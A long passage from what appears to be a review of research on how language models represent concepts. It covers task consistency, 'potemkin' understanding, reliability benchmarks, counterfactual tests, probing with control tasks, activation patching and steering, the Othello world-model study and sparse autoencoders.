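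The choice of items also made it easy for maps to agree. More than half of the 435 pairs combine a tool with an animal, so two maps that did little more than separate the categories would match closely. People's maps showed little structure within each category. Using thirty kinds of fruit instead would make the test harder for both people and models. The human maps pool the answers of several people, so they show consistency across tasks for the group, but not for any one person.

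GPT-3 dates from 2020, and researchers do not seem to have repeated all three tasks with current models. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the 2023 result as evidence that models' concepts vary with the task. Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 models on a single task, so their results cannot show whether another task would have given the same map. When Suresh's group let some models reason step by step, the models' maps moved closer to people's, but only some models became more consistent across tasks, and none came near the human figures.

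### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete such a poem, it supplied "soft" as a rhyme for "out", then correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* to introduce the term *potemkin*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

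Their argument starts from the way exams work. A teacher can infer from a few answers that a student understands haiku, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every example wrong in the same way. To make this precise, let an interpretation *f* of a concept label each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, let *f*\* be the correct interpretation, and let *F*ₕ contain all the interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions *S* is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set for which

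$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A person who answers the keystone correctly must therefore interpret the concept correctly. This inference can fail for a model, which may misunderstand haiku in ways that no person does. An exam designed for people is valid for models only if it also rules out the ways models misunderstand the concept.

The researchers used definitions as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could also classify examples, generate an example that met given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. For generating,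 the rates ranged from 0.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.62 for Qwen2-VL.

The models misclassified about 28% of the examples, but the reported error rate is twice that. Guessing gets half of those questions right, so the researchers doubled the share of errors to make 1 mean chance. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, complains that this makes the numbers look bigger. But the post also halves the rates for generating and editing, which the researchers had not doubled. Models did fail about 40% of the time on those tasks.

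The post's other criticisms are stronger. Students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so a definition is a poor keystone even for people. Some of the material is also contestable. The examples of psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists hired online decided which biases each post showed. Most importantly, the study has no measured human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rhyme failure "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". They may be right about that example, but nobody knows how the overall rates compare with people's, such as how often people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with the behavioural scientists about a Reddit post.

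A supplementary analysis added correct classifications to the keystone to see whether a longer exam would predict understanding better, but the improvement was modest. However, the analysis counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. If errors were independent, a model with the average error rate of 28% would do this about 4% of the time, and even a model that was right 95% of the time would do it only 60% of the time.

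Another of their tests avoids disputed labels by checking a model's answers against each other. The model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, then judges in a separate conversation which of the two it is. With the same doubling undone, the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32% and the reasoning model o3-mini in under 2%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, also contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. So even in early 2025, some models rarely contradicted themselves in this way. But a model can be consistent and still be wrong about a concept, for example by always calling a metaphor a simile.

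Philosophers have also questioned the conclusion that such understanding is an illusion. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that a language model contains many partly independent mechanisms, and that explaining a rhyme scheme may rely on different ones from writing a poem. GPT-4o could explain the scheme and detect its own error, so it had some of the relevant knowledge. The wrong rhyme doesn't show whether the mechanism for rhyming was missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden by another. On this account, the model has some kind of understanding, but one much less like a person's. In people, explaining and doing normally draw on the same knowledge, which is why teachers can take one as evidence of the other.

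### Separating chance and wording from the concept

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so a model can contradict itself without any change in the question, as GPT-3.5 often did in the odd-one-out task. A researcher who compares two tasks must first find out how well each task agrees with itself. If two tasks *A* and *B* give maps that correlate at *r*ₐᵦ, and repeating each task gives correlations of *r*ₐₐ and *r*ᵦᵦ, the correlation without random noise would be about

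$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

For example, if the correlation were 0.6 between the tasks and 0.8 and 0.7 within them, the corrected correlation would be 0.80. About half of the apparent inconsistency, meaning the shortfall from 1, would be noise. If the repeats also use new wordings, the correction removes the effect of wording too, and the remaining shortfall comes from the change of task.

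That shortfall can still reflect how the question is asked. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested models' linguistic ability in two ways, by reading the probabilities they gave to sentences and by prompting them with questions. In the best-resourced languages, accuracy was 0.473 higher with probabilities than with prompts for the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has one billion parameters, but only 0.070 higher for the 27-billion-parameter model. The study tested knowledge of language, not of concepts such as *lemon*, but it shows that a small model can easily seem to lack knowledge that it has but does not show in its answers to prompts.

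The best evidence on how reliably current models answer comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests elementary skills with 136 families of four similar questions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and others involve reordering letters or following simple instructions. The questions in a family differ in names, layout or details but require the same skill. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

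Besides ordinary accuracy, the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four questions correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in a row. If it got question *j* right in *c*ⱼ of the six runs, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

where each factor is the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct. This is a severe standard. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family has an accuracy of 96%, but its score for the family is only one third.

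| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Chance variation explains only part of their failures. Gemini 4 Carbon had an accuracy of 95.6%, so if its errors were spread at random, its family score would be 0.956¹⁶, or 49%. It scored 80.5% because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half came from questions it answered correctly in some runs.

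A missing skill doesn't explain the pattern well either. A model that couldn't count would tend to fail all four counting questions in a family. Gemini 4 Carbon answered a given question correctly in all four runs 93.8% of the time. If its failures on different questions were independent, it would do this for all four questions in a family 77.4% of the time (0.938⁴), close to the 80.5% it achieved. Its failure on one question is therefore a weak predictor of failure on another. Yet different models often failed the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 errors in 108 runs, while the other three variants together produced 11 errors. Something in particular questions seems to prevent models from applying a skill they otherwise have.

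Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. This share is approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, itself one of the 18, labelled the causes, though repeating the labelling with Gemini 4 Carbon gave 72%. Extra reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A researcher can learn little about a model's concept of a mug from such visual failures, since a person with poor eyesight might also miscount the mugs.

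The test also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people. Kelly and colleagues gave one question from each family to four people and dropped questions that fewer than three of them solved. Even on the remaining questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, and the five best models beat that on a single try. The people never answered variants or repeated a question. If their errors were independent, they would get all four variants of a question right about 68% of the time with one try at each, and the models faced a harder test than that. The researchers also chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on everyday questions.

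People and models fail on different kinds of questions. Among the questions the researchers first wrote, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and found counting objects and reading text in pictures among the easiest. Human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64 across 19 kinds of questions.

In *CogGym*, repeated answers from one model varied little. Comparing a model's repeated answers with answers from several people would be misleading, because people differ from one another and each person's own answers also vary. A fair comparison would ask the same person again on another day and in another format. The studies of tools and reptiles, potemkins, and elementary skills did not measure this, so how much more consistent people are than current models remains unknown.

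### Moving a concept into a changed world

The strongest test of a model's flexibility is a setting that contradicts the text it was trained on. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this with directions and colours. They represented a direction as a grid of zeros with a single 1, whose position might mean "northeast", and a colour as its red, green and blue values. The prompt gave the names for one part of the space, such as north and east or various shades of red, and the model had to name points in another part.

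Text on the web is full of colour codes, so GPT-3 could have memorised the answers. The researchers therefore rotated the space. If the point for *north* now lies in the east, the point for *south* must lie in the west. For words such as *left* and *right*, they swapped the members of each pair. These changes break any memorised link between a name and a point but preserve the relations among the names. As a control, they also shuffled the names at random, which destroys the relations as well. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was correct.

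| Words | Ordinary world | Rotated or swapped | Shuffled | Guessing among the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Left*, *up* and similar | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | Under 1% |

Rotation hardly affected GPT-3's accuracy but shuffling lowered it, so GPT-3 was using the relations among the words. Four smaller GPT-2 models did poorly in every world. GPT-3's accuracy was modest, though, and the scoring was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". (The paper reports over 40% for colours in its text but 23% in its table.) The result is good evidence that a text-only model from 2020 had learned some of the structure of these domains, but weak evidence that it could use that structure reliably.

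*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models on ordinary tasks and on *counterfactual* versions, which follow the same logic under an altered rule. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the study covered 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. A separate check tested whether the model understood the new rule, so that misreading the rule would not be mistaken for failing to apply it. GPT-4 usually passed this check but still did substantially worse on the altered tasks, including one that rotated directions in space. Most scores stayed above chance, which suggests that the models had some general ability but also depended on the familiar versions.

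*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) uses a design that shows where such a failure happens. It tests image generators on 1,092 groups of three prompts. In each group, one prompt follows the real laws of nature, one changes a law and states the visible result, and one changes the law but leaves the model to work out the result. A researcher could test a language model the same way by asking whether lemonade needs sugar, then asking again after saying that lemons are sweet and lemonade needs no sugar, and finally after saying only that lemons are sweet. A model that fails only the last version can accept the change but cannot work out how it affects related facts about lemons.

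Current models still sometimes fall back on familiar patterns. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about 8% of wrong answers solved the well-known version of an altered riddle or accepted a false premise. Queloz and Beckmann describe a possible cause. Two groups of researchers found a mechanism in language models that correctly identifies whether an argument is valid, but other mechanisms, which respond to whether its content is plausible, can override it. A model may therefore represent the right relations and still answer wrongly about a changed world because a stronger habit overrides them. People have such habits too. In Kelly's study, three of the four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

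## Reading concepts from hidden states and checking that they are used

A model may answer a question about lemons wrongly because a habit overrides its concept of them, so researchers also examine the hidden states of models with open weights. They first check whether they can predict a property such as sourness from the states, then alter the states to see whether the output changes as expected.

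### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher has sourness ratings for 500 foods. To train a probe for sourness, the researcher would take these steps:

1. Run the model on each food's name, alone or in a fixed sentence, and save the hidden states from every layer.
2. Choose a position. The last token of the name is the usual choice, because the state at *lemon* in *lemon sorbet* cannot yet reflect *sorbet*.
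3. Choose a layer, using foods that will play no part in the final test.
4. Find one weight for each number in the hidden state, so that the weighted sum comes close to people's ratings.
5. Use those weights to predict the ratings of foods that the probe has never seen.

The fourth step usually uses *ridge regression*. If *y* is a food's rating and *h* its hidden state, the weights *w* are

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\ \sum_i\big(y_i-h_i^{\top}w\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

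The first term is the error on the training foods, and the second penalises large weights. Without the penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights could match the ratings of 400 foods exactly without learning anything about sourness. The same procedure works for many other properties, including semantic roles.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) illustrates how much these choices matter. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on the hidden states of the text-only Llama-2 models to predict where places are and when people and works date from. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Adding a question about a place's location to the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy noticeably. For newspaper headlines, the state at a full stop added to the end worked better than the state at the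 last word. They also kept all the works of each artist or author on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise a probe could learn when Stephen King was writing and use that to predict the date of a book it had not seen.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe is also trained, so a good score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels have nothing to do with meaning, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

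If a probe sorts words into sour and not sour with 85% accuracy but also gets 80% on random labels, the 85% is weak evidence about the model, because the probe could have got most of its score by memorising words. A probe that gets 78% on the real labels and 52% on random ones, where guessing would get 50%, would provide much better evidence despite its lower score.

Hewitt and Liang found a contrast of this kind when they probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. This is one reason researchers usually prefer linear probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still defines selectivity the same way.

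Control probes can score high only when the same words occur in both training and test, in different sentences, because a probe can't predict the random label of a word it wasn't trained on. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels across whole sequences of symbols, and its control probes scored at chance while nearly all the real ones were close to perfect. Testing on unseen concepts therefore already prevents the memorising that Hewitt and Liang worried about. A control score above chance would then point to a leak between training and test, such as the same food appearing under two names.

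Ratings need a slightly different measure, because a probe's prediction of sourness is more or less close and not simply right or wrong. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares the sizes of the errors:

$$\text{error reduction}=1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

If a probe's average error is 2.0 points with shuffled ratings and 1.2 with the real ones, the real ratings reduce the error by 40%.

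*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a control score measures the probe alone. The paper's new probing method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. That made it look like the least selective method, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own results show that the score depends on the model as well as the probe. The same linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first, and they suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

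### Colour, place and time

Even a selective probe may be detecting something simpler than the property it was built to find, as two well-known studies and the replies to them illustrate.

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) used 330 colour samples, each named by 51 people. It compared language models' vectors for the 18 most common names with positions in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look. The vectors came from BERT and two related text-only models, all from 2020 or earlier. When BERT read the names in sentences such as *the skirt is red*, distances between the vectors in its best layer had a correlation of 0.24 with distances in CIELAB. The correlation was 0.23 for fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

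They also trained a linear map from the vectors to the colour space. Its selectivity was 0.78 for the best language model, 0.72 for fastText, and 0.70 to 0.72 for simple statistics of which words occur together. The other methods scored nearly as high as the best language model, although Abdou and colleagues describe the language models as markedly better.

The linear map is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers represented a sample that some people call green and others blue by averaging the vectors for *green* and *blue*. The test used new samples but the same 18 names, so the probe could learn a position for each name during training and average those positions, whatever vectors represented the names. Random vectors might therefore do almost as well, and the control, which shuffled the samples' colours, would not reveal this. The comparison of distances avoids this problem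 because it involves no training. It supports a real but modest match between colour words and perceived colour.

Gurnee and Tegmark used a much larger dataset of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. With the largest Llama-2 model, their linear probes explained 91% of the variation in latitude and longitude and 84% of the variation in year of death. For places within New York City, the probes explained only 36% of the variation in latitude and longitude. More flexible probes hardly improved on the linear ones.

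Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection themselves, which is that the map might be in the probe and not in the model. The hidden states might carry only separate signals for being in France, being in Japan and so on, and the probe could learn during training which coordinates go with each signal. To test this, they withheld one country at a time. For each place in that country, they calculated the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing would give 0.5. The figure was 0.07 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 0.16 when it had not. The probe tended to place withheld countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map in the model, because signals for larger regions could produce the same result.

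In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static embeddings. The table gives the share of variation each source of information explained on the same test items.

| Source | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, a static embedding, averaged over the words of the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
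| The average for the true country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The high scores are less impressive than they seem, because placing every location at the centre of its country would beat Llama-2 (last row). Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated with the true positions at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. GloVe's correlations were close to zero, so Llama-2 did contain some finer information about location.

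Part of Llama-2's advantage came from distinguishing between places or people that share a name, such as Paris or Henry. Barenholtz also tested static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which avoid this ambiguity because each article covers a specific place or person. On the items they covered, these vectors explained 79% of the variation in position, compared with about 90% for Llama-2, and predicted year of death about as well as Llama-2 did. Their typical error on places was much larger, at 2,448 km compared with 758 km. The article vectors also had an unusual advantage, because the places and people in the data set came largely from Wikipedia.

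When Barenholtz withheld whole continents, every system did worse than it would have by always guessing the average of the withheld positions. This test is harsh because a probe trained without any African places has no examples of how the model's coordinates translate into real ones in Africa, so its failure there is not good evidence that the model lacks a map.

Barenholtz claims only that reading coordinates from language models' hidden states cannot establish that they have one, not that they lack one. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) suggests why the two kinds of system agree. It derives map-like sheets for places and circles for recurring times from the statistics of word use, and finds similar shapes in large language models. Both systems contain this information, and a map learned from word statistics still counts as a map, but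 finding one is no reason to think that the larger network has built something that word statistics could not supply.

The same caution applies to emotions. In a 2026 study, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters with particular emotions without using the emotion's name or a synonym. They wanted to find representations of emotions rather than of emotion words. But a story about grief that never uses the word *grief* can still contain the other words people use when they write about it. Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in similar stories about 12 emotions, and these averages were enough to identify the right emotion for 41 to 51% of the stories, compared with about 8% by guessing.

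### How much of the senses is in word vectors

Two studies from 2026 measured how well static vectors predict sensorimotor norms. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) had Mandarin speakers rate words on the eleven dimensions of the Lancaster norms. They then trained ridge regressions to predict these ratings from static vectors for 2,859 of the words, and tested the predictions on words left out of training. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision. Distances between words computed from the predicted ratings correlated at 0.54 with those computed from the real ratings.

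Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, did the same for 34,110 entries in the English norms, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Always guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.028. A small neural network that took Word2Vec's static vectors as input reduced this by 43%, to 0.016. BERT's vectors did no better, but BERT received each word without a sentence, so it could not use context.

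Gupta and colleagues found their lowest errors for taste and smell, while Chen and colleagues found their lowest correlations there. The distribution of the ratings probably explains this apparent disagreement. In the Chinese norms, more than 80% of words score below 1 out of 5 on these senses, so a prediction near zero gives a low error for most of them. But the rank correlation also depends on whether *justice* scores slightly higher for taste than *Tuesday*, which is mostly noise. The vectors still seem to distinguish food from other things. For *breakfast*, people rated taste 4.5 and the probe predicted 3.0, compared with 0.5 for *longing*. Reporting only one of the two measures could easily mislead readers.

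A probe that finds visual strength in a large model's hidden states therefore shows that the model adds something only if the probe outperforms one trained on the static vectors for the same words.

### Concepts inferred from definitions

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, by Ningyu Xu's group, is the most thorough attempt to show that hidden states contain more than word vectors do. It gave the model a definition and had it work out the word, whereas most studies give the model a word, which may be ambiguous. The prompt contained a few definitions of other things, each followed by an arrow and the right word, then a new definition and an arrow. The researchers recorded whether the model supplied the right word, and took its hidden state at the final arrow in the second-to-last layer as its representation of the concept.

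The researchers tested 67 base models, mostly on the THINGS objects. LLaMA3-70B, a text-only model from 2024, gave the right word for 79.5% of definitions after one example and 89.5% after 24, with little gain beyond that. Shuffling the words of a definition made its answers worse, so it was not relying on the vocabulary alone. In another test, the prompt included the definition being asked about, paired with a random letter as its answer. When that was the only example, the model copied the letter. As the researchers added correct examples for other things, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

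The arrangement of concepts was also stable. Ningyu Xu and colleagues used 120 examples to obtain a reference arrangement, then compared it with the arrangements from shorter prompts. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. Only the surrounding examples changed, while each definition and the task stayed the same. The result therefore shows that irrelevant material hardly disturbs the arrangement, but leaves open whether the concept of a lemon stays the same when the model is choosing one for a sauce instead of defining it.

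Models whose arrangements were closer to LLaMA3-70B's also did better on other tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. Larger models with more training data tend to improve in both respects, so the similar arrangement may not be the reason they score higher.

The researchers next used the hidden states to predict human judgements:

| Human judgements | LLaMA3-70B | FastText | Sense vectors |
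|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings for 999 word pairs (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Category of an object, from 23 | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

The sense vectors are also static, but each meaning of a word has its own vector. The noise ceiling in the odd-one-out task was 67.7%, so LLaMA3-70B covered 56% of the distance from chance to the ceiling, compared with 30% for FastText and 48% for the sense vectors. LLaMA3-70B scored about the same as the small Qwen3-VL models did when they saw the photographs and reasoned before answering. The gaps were largest for colour, followed by texture, which people had seen in photographs and the model had not.

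These comparisons favour the language model in one respect, because it had a definition, which often names the object's category, while FastText had only the word. Averaging FastText's vectors over the words of the definition would be a fairer baseline. The extra information could matter in the odd-one-out task, where the language model's advantage over the sense vectors is small.

The last test measured flexibility, using human ratings of things in nine categories on features such as size, speed and danger, which gave 52 combinations of category and feature. A cheetah, for instance, ranks near the top for speed among animals but not for size. For each combination, the researchers prompted the model with the two extremes, such as a whale and an ant for size, and asked it to rate the other members. They subtracted the hidden state for the ant from the one for the whale to get a direction for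 size, then measured how far along it each animal lay. The results correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations, with a median correlation of 0.82. The correlation was lowest for the age of clothing. GloVe, the best static embedding for this task, did worse on most combinations.

The researchers did not train a probe on human ratings, so the usual objection that the probe learned the task does not apply. But the prompt had just asked for a rating, and they read the hidden state from which the model was about to produce one, so the test is close to asking the model for the rating outright. It is good evidence that the model can bring out different features of a cheetah on request. It does not show whether size is present in the hidden state when the prompt has not asked about it. Ningyu Xu's group also notes that models do not necessarily use these representations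 when they generate ordinary text.

### Categories and their typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about the fine structure of models' concepts. The researchers took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic 1970s experiments in which people judged how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. They grouped the items by their vectors in more than 40 models and compared the groups with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 in their best layers. BERT-large, from 2018, scored 0.60, and Word2Vec and GloVe did about as well as the large models.

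Typicality was harder to find. Shani and colleagues reasoned that if a model represents robins as typical birds, its vector for *bird* should be closer to *robin* than to *penguin*. They correlated this closeness with people's ratings of typicality. For most of the models that generate text, the correlation was below 0.15. BERT reached 0.38, and the static embeddings were in the same range. They conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but not their internal structure.

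The choice of vectors weakens this conclusion. The typicality scores came from the models' input layer, where attention has not yet combined any information and a long word may still be split into pieces. The layers that separated the categories best did even worse on typicality, but closeness to the word *bird* is an indirect measure of it in any layer. A low score may mean only that the model does not store typicality as distance from the category's name. Ningyu Xu's group found graded judgements of size and speed using a prompt that set up the scale. Training a probe on typicality in some categories and testing it on others would give stronger evidence.

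Shani and colleagues also report that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. Their efficiency measure gives better scores to groups whose members lie close together. The program that formed the models' groups searches for such groups, so its groups will tend to score better than categories formed in any other way. The result may therefore have little to do with how people and models think about concepts.

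### Changing a hidden state

To find out whether a model uses what a probe has found, researchers intervene while the model is running.

*Patching* copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher might run the model on the unfinished sentence "She tasted the lemon and found it very" and save the hidden state at *lemon* in layer 10. The researcher then runs the model on "She tasted the honey and found it very", replaces the state at *honey* in layer 10 with the saved one, and lets the later layers continue. If the model uses what is stored at that position, *sour* should become more likely as the next word.

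To put a number on the effect, let *d* be the logarithm of the probability of *sour* minus that of *sweet*. Suppose *d* is 3 in the lemon sentence, −2 in the honey sentence, and 1 in the honey sentence after the patch. The patch has then transferred

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{honey}}}{d_{\text{lemon}}-d_{\text{honey}}}=\frac{1-(-2)}{3-(-2)}=60\%$$

of the difference. But it has transferred everything else about lemons too, including that they are yellow and grow on trees. To test sourness alone, the researcher can exchange only the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction *u*, a vector of length 1:

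$$h'_{\text{honey}}=h_{\text{honey}}+\big[(h_{\text{lemon}}-h_{\text{honey}})^{\top}u\big]\,u$$

If *u* really carries sourness, the model should now call the honey sour and still say that bees made it.

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state without a second run. The direction is often the average hidden state for sour foods minus the average for sweet ones, multiplied by a strength the researcher chooses. Random directions of the same length make a good control, since any large change may disturb the output. Gurnee and Tegmark did something similar with a single unit in Llama-2 7B whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a work's title, its creator and the words "was written in 19", and fixed the unit's activity at different values. The model's prediction of the decade changed for a song, a film and a book. Three works are enough to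 show that the effect can occur, but too few to measure how reliable it is. The result is still better evidence that the model uses the information than any of their probes provided, though it concerns dates rather than places.

A researcher can also remove a direction and see whether the model stops calling lemons sour. If it doesn't, other directions may still contain the information. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". After the removal, a researcher can train a new probe to check whether the information is gone.

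All these methods can put a model into a state that no text would produce. If a researcher adds a very strong sourness direction, *sour* may become more likely because the later layers are malfunctioning. Even a patch can combine parts that never occur together, such as the sourness of a lemon with everything else about honey. The risk is smaller if the change stays within the range seen in ordinary sentences, if its effect grows steadily with its strength, and if answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

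### A model that tracks a game board

The best-known early example of the whole sequence, from probe to intervention, used the board game Othello rather than concepts from ordinary language. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random games. Othello players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any of their opponent's discs that they trap between their own. The model received only lists of moves, such as E3 or F4, with no board or rules, and learned to predict a legal next move.

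The model's top choice of move was illegal in 0.01% of cases. To rule out memorising, the researchers trained another copy without any games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell from the hidden states whether each square was empty, black or white. A small neural network was wrong for 1.7% of squares in the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, which suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated form. However, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, a 2023 follow-up, showed that linear probes work once the labels distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. So when a probe fails, the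 researcher may only have chosen the wrong labels.

To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues picked a square, for example one with a white disc, and nudged the hidden state until the probe reported a black disc there:

$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial\,\mathcal{L}\big(p(x),B'\big)}{\partial x}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's reading of the state, *B′* is the altered board, and 𝓛 measures how far apart they are. Each step of size α moves the state closer to one that the probe would read as *B′*. Changing the state in one layer was not enough, because later layers also draw on the unaltered states from earlier moves and partly restore the old board. The researchers repeated the change in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. The model's predictions then shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

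This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone. It shows that learning to predict sequences can lead a network to build and use a model of the state underlying them. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found the board layout in seven other language models trained on the game. But an Othello position follows exactly from the moves, and the original network had nothing else to learn. A text about lemonade leaves most facts about lemons unstated, so predicting it depends less on keeping track of them all.

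### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and patches require the researcher to decide in advance which property to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* searches for properties without such guidance. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a short list of active features, chosen from a much longer list, and to rebuild the state from them. In the simplest version, the features *f* and the rebuilt state *ĥ* are

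$$f=\max(0,\;W_1h+b_1),\qquad \hat h=W_2f+b_2$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

The first term makes the rebuilt state accurate. The second keeps most features at zero, which makes them easier to interpret, as in the odd-one-out maps. The researcher then names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Each feature *j* has a direction *v*ⱼ in the hidden states, a column of *W*₂, so the researcher can *clamp* the feature, or set it to a value *c*, by adding (*c* − *f*ⱼ)*v*ⱼ to the state.

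Chlapanis and colleagues, whose models mentioned too few feelings when listing the properties of abstract words, also used published autoencoders to identify features in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. Their stimuli were based on 425 nouns that existing norms classify as sensorimotor, emotional, social or abstract. For each noun, they had another model write ten sentences ending in it, then deleted the noun and recorded which features were active just before it would have appeared. A feature became a candidate for a category if it was typically active for at least five nouns in that category.

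They then gave the models prompts asking for the properties of the 751 nouns from their rating task and correlated each candidate feature's activity with people's ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature reached a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8. Correlations were lower for space, quantity and time. Picking the best of many candidates inflates a correlation, but with 751 words, even the best of 10,000 unrelated features would almost never exceed 0.2 by chance. The selection matters more for another of their findings, that some features matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did, because those features were picked from many candidates and the model's ratings were not. Static vectors also predict sensory ratings well, so the correlations do not show that the features contain anything beyond word associations.

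Finally, the researchers clamped the best feature for each dimension to a high value in Gemma 3 4B and repeated the property-listing task.

| Clamped feature | Properties expected to increase | Change in their share |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Social | +14.7% |
| Internal state | Feelings and other internal states | +9.4% |
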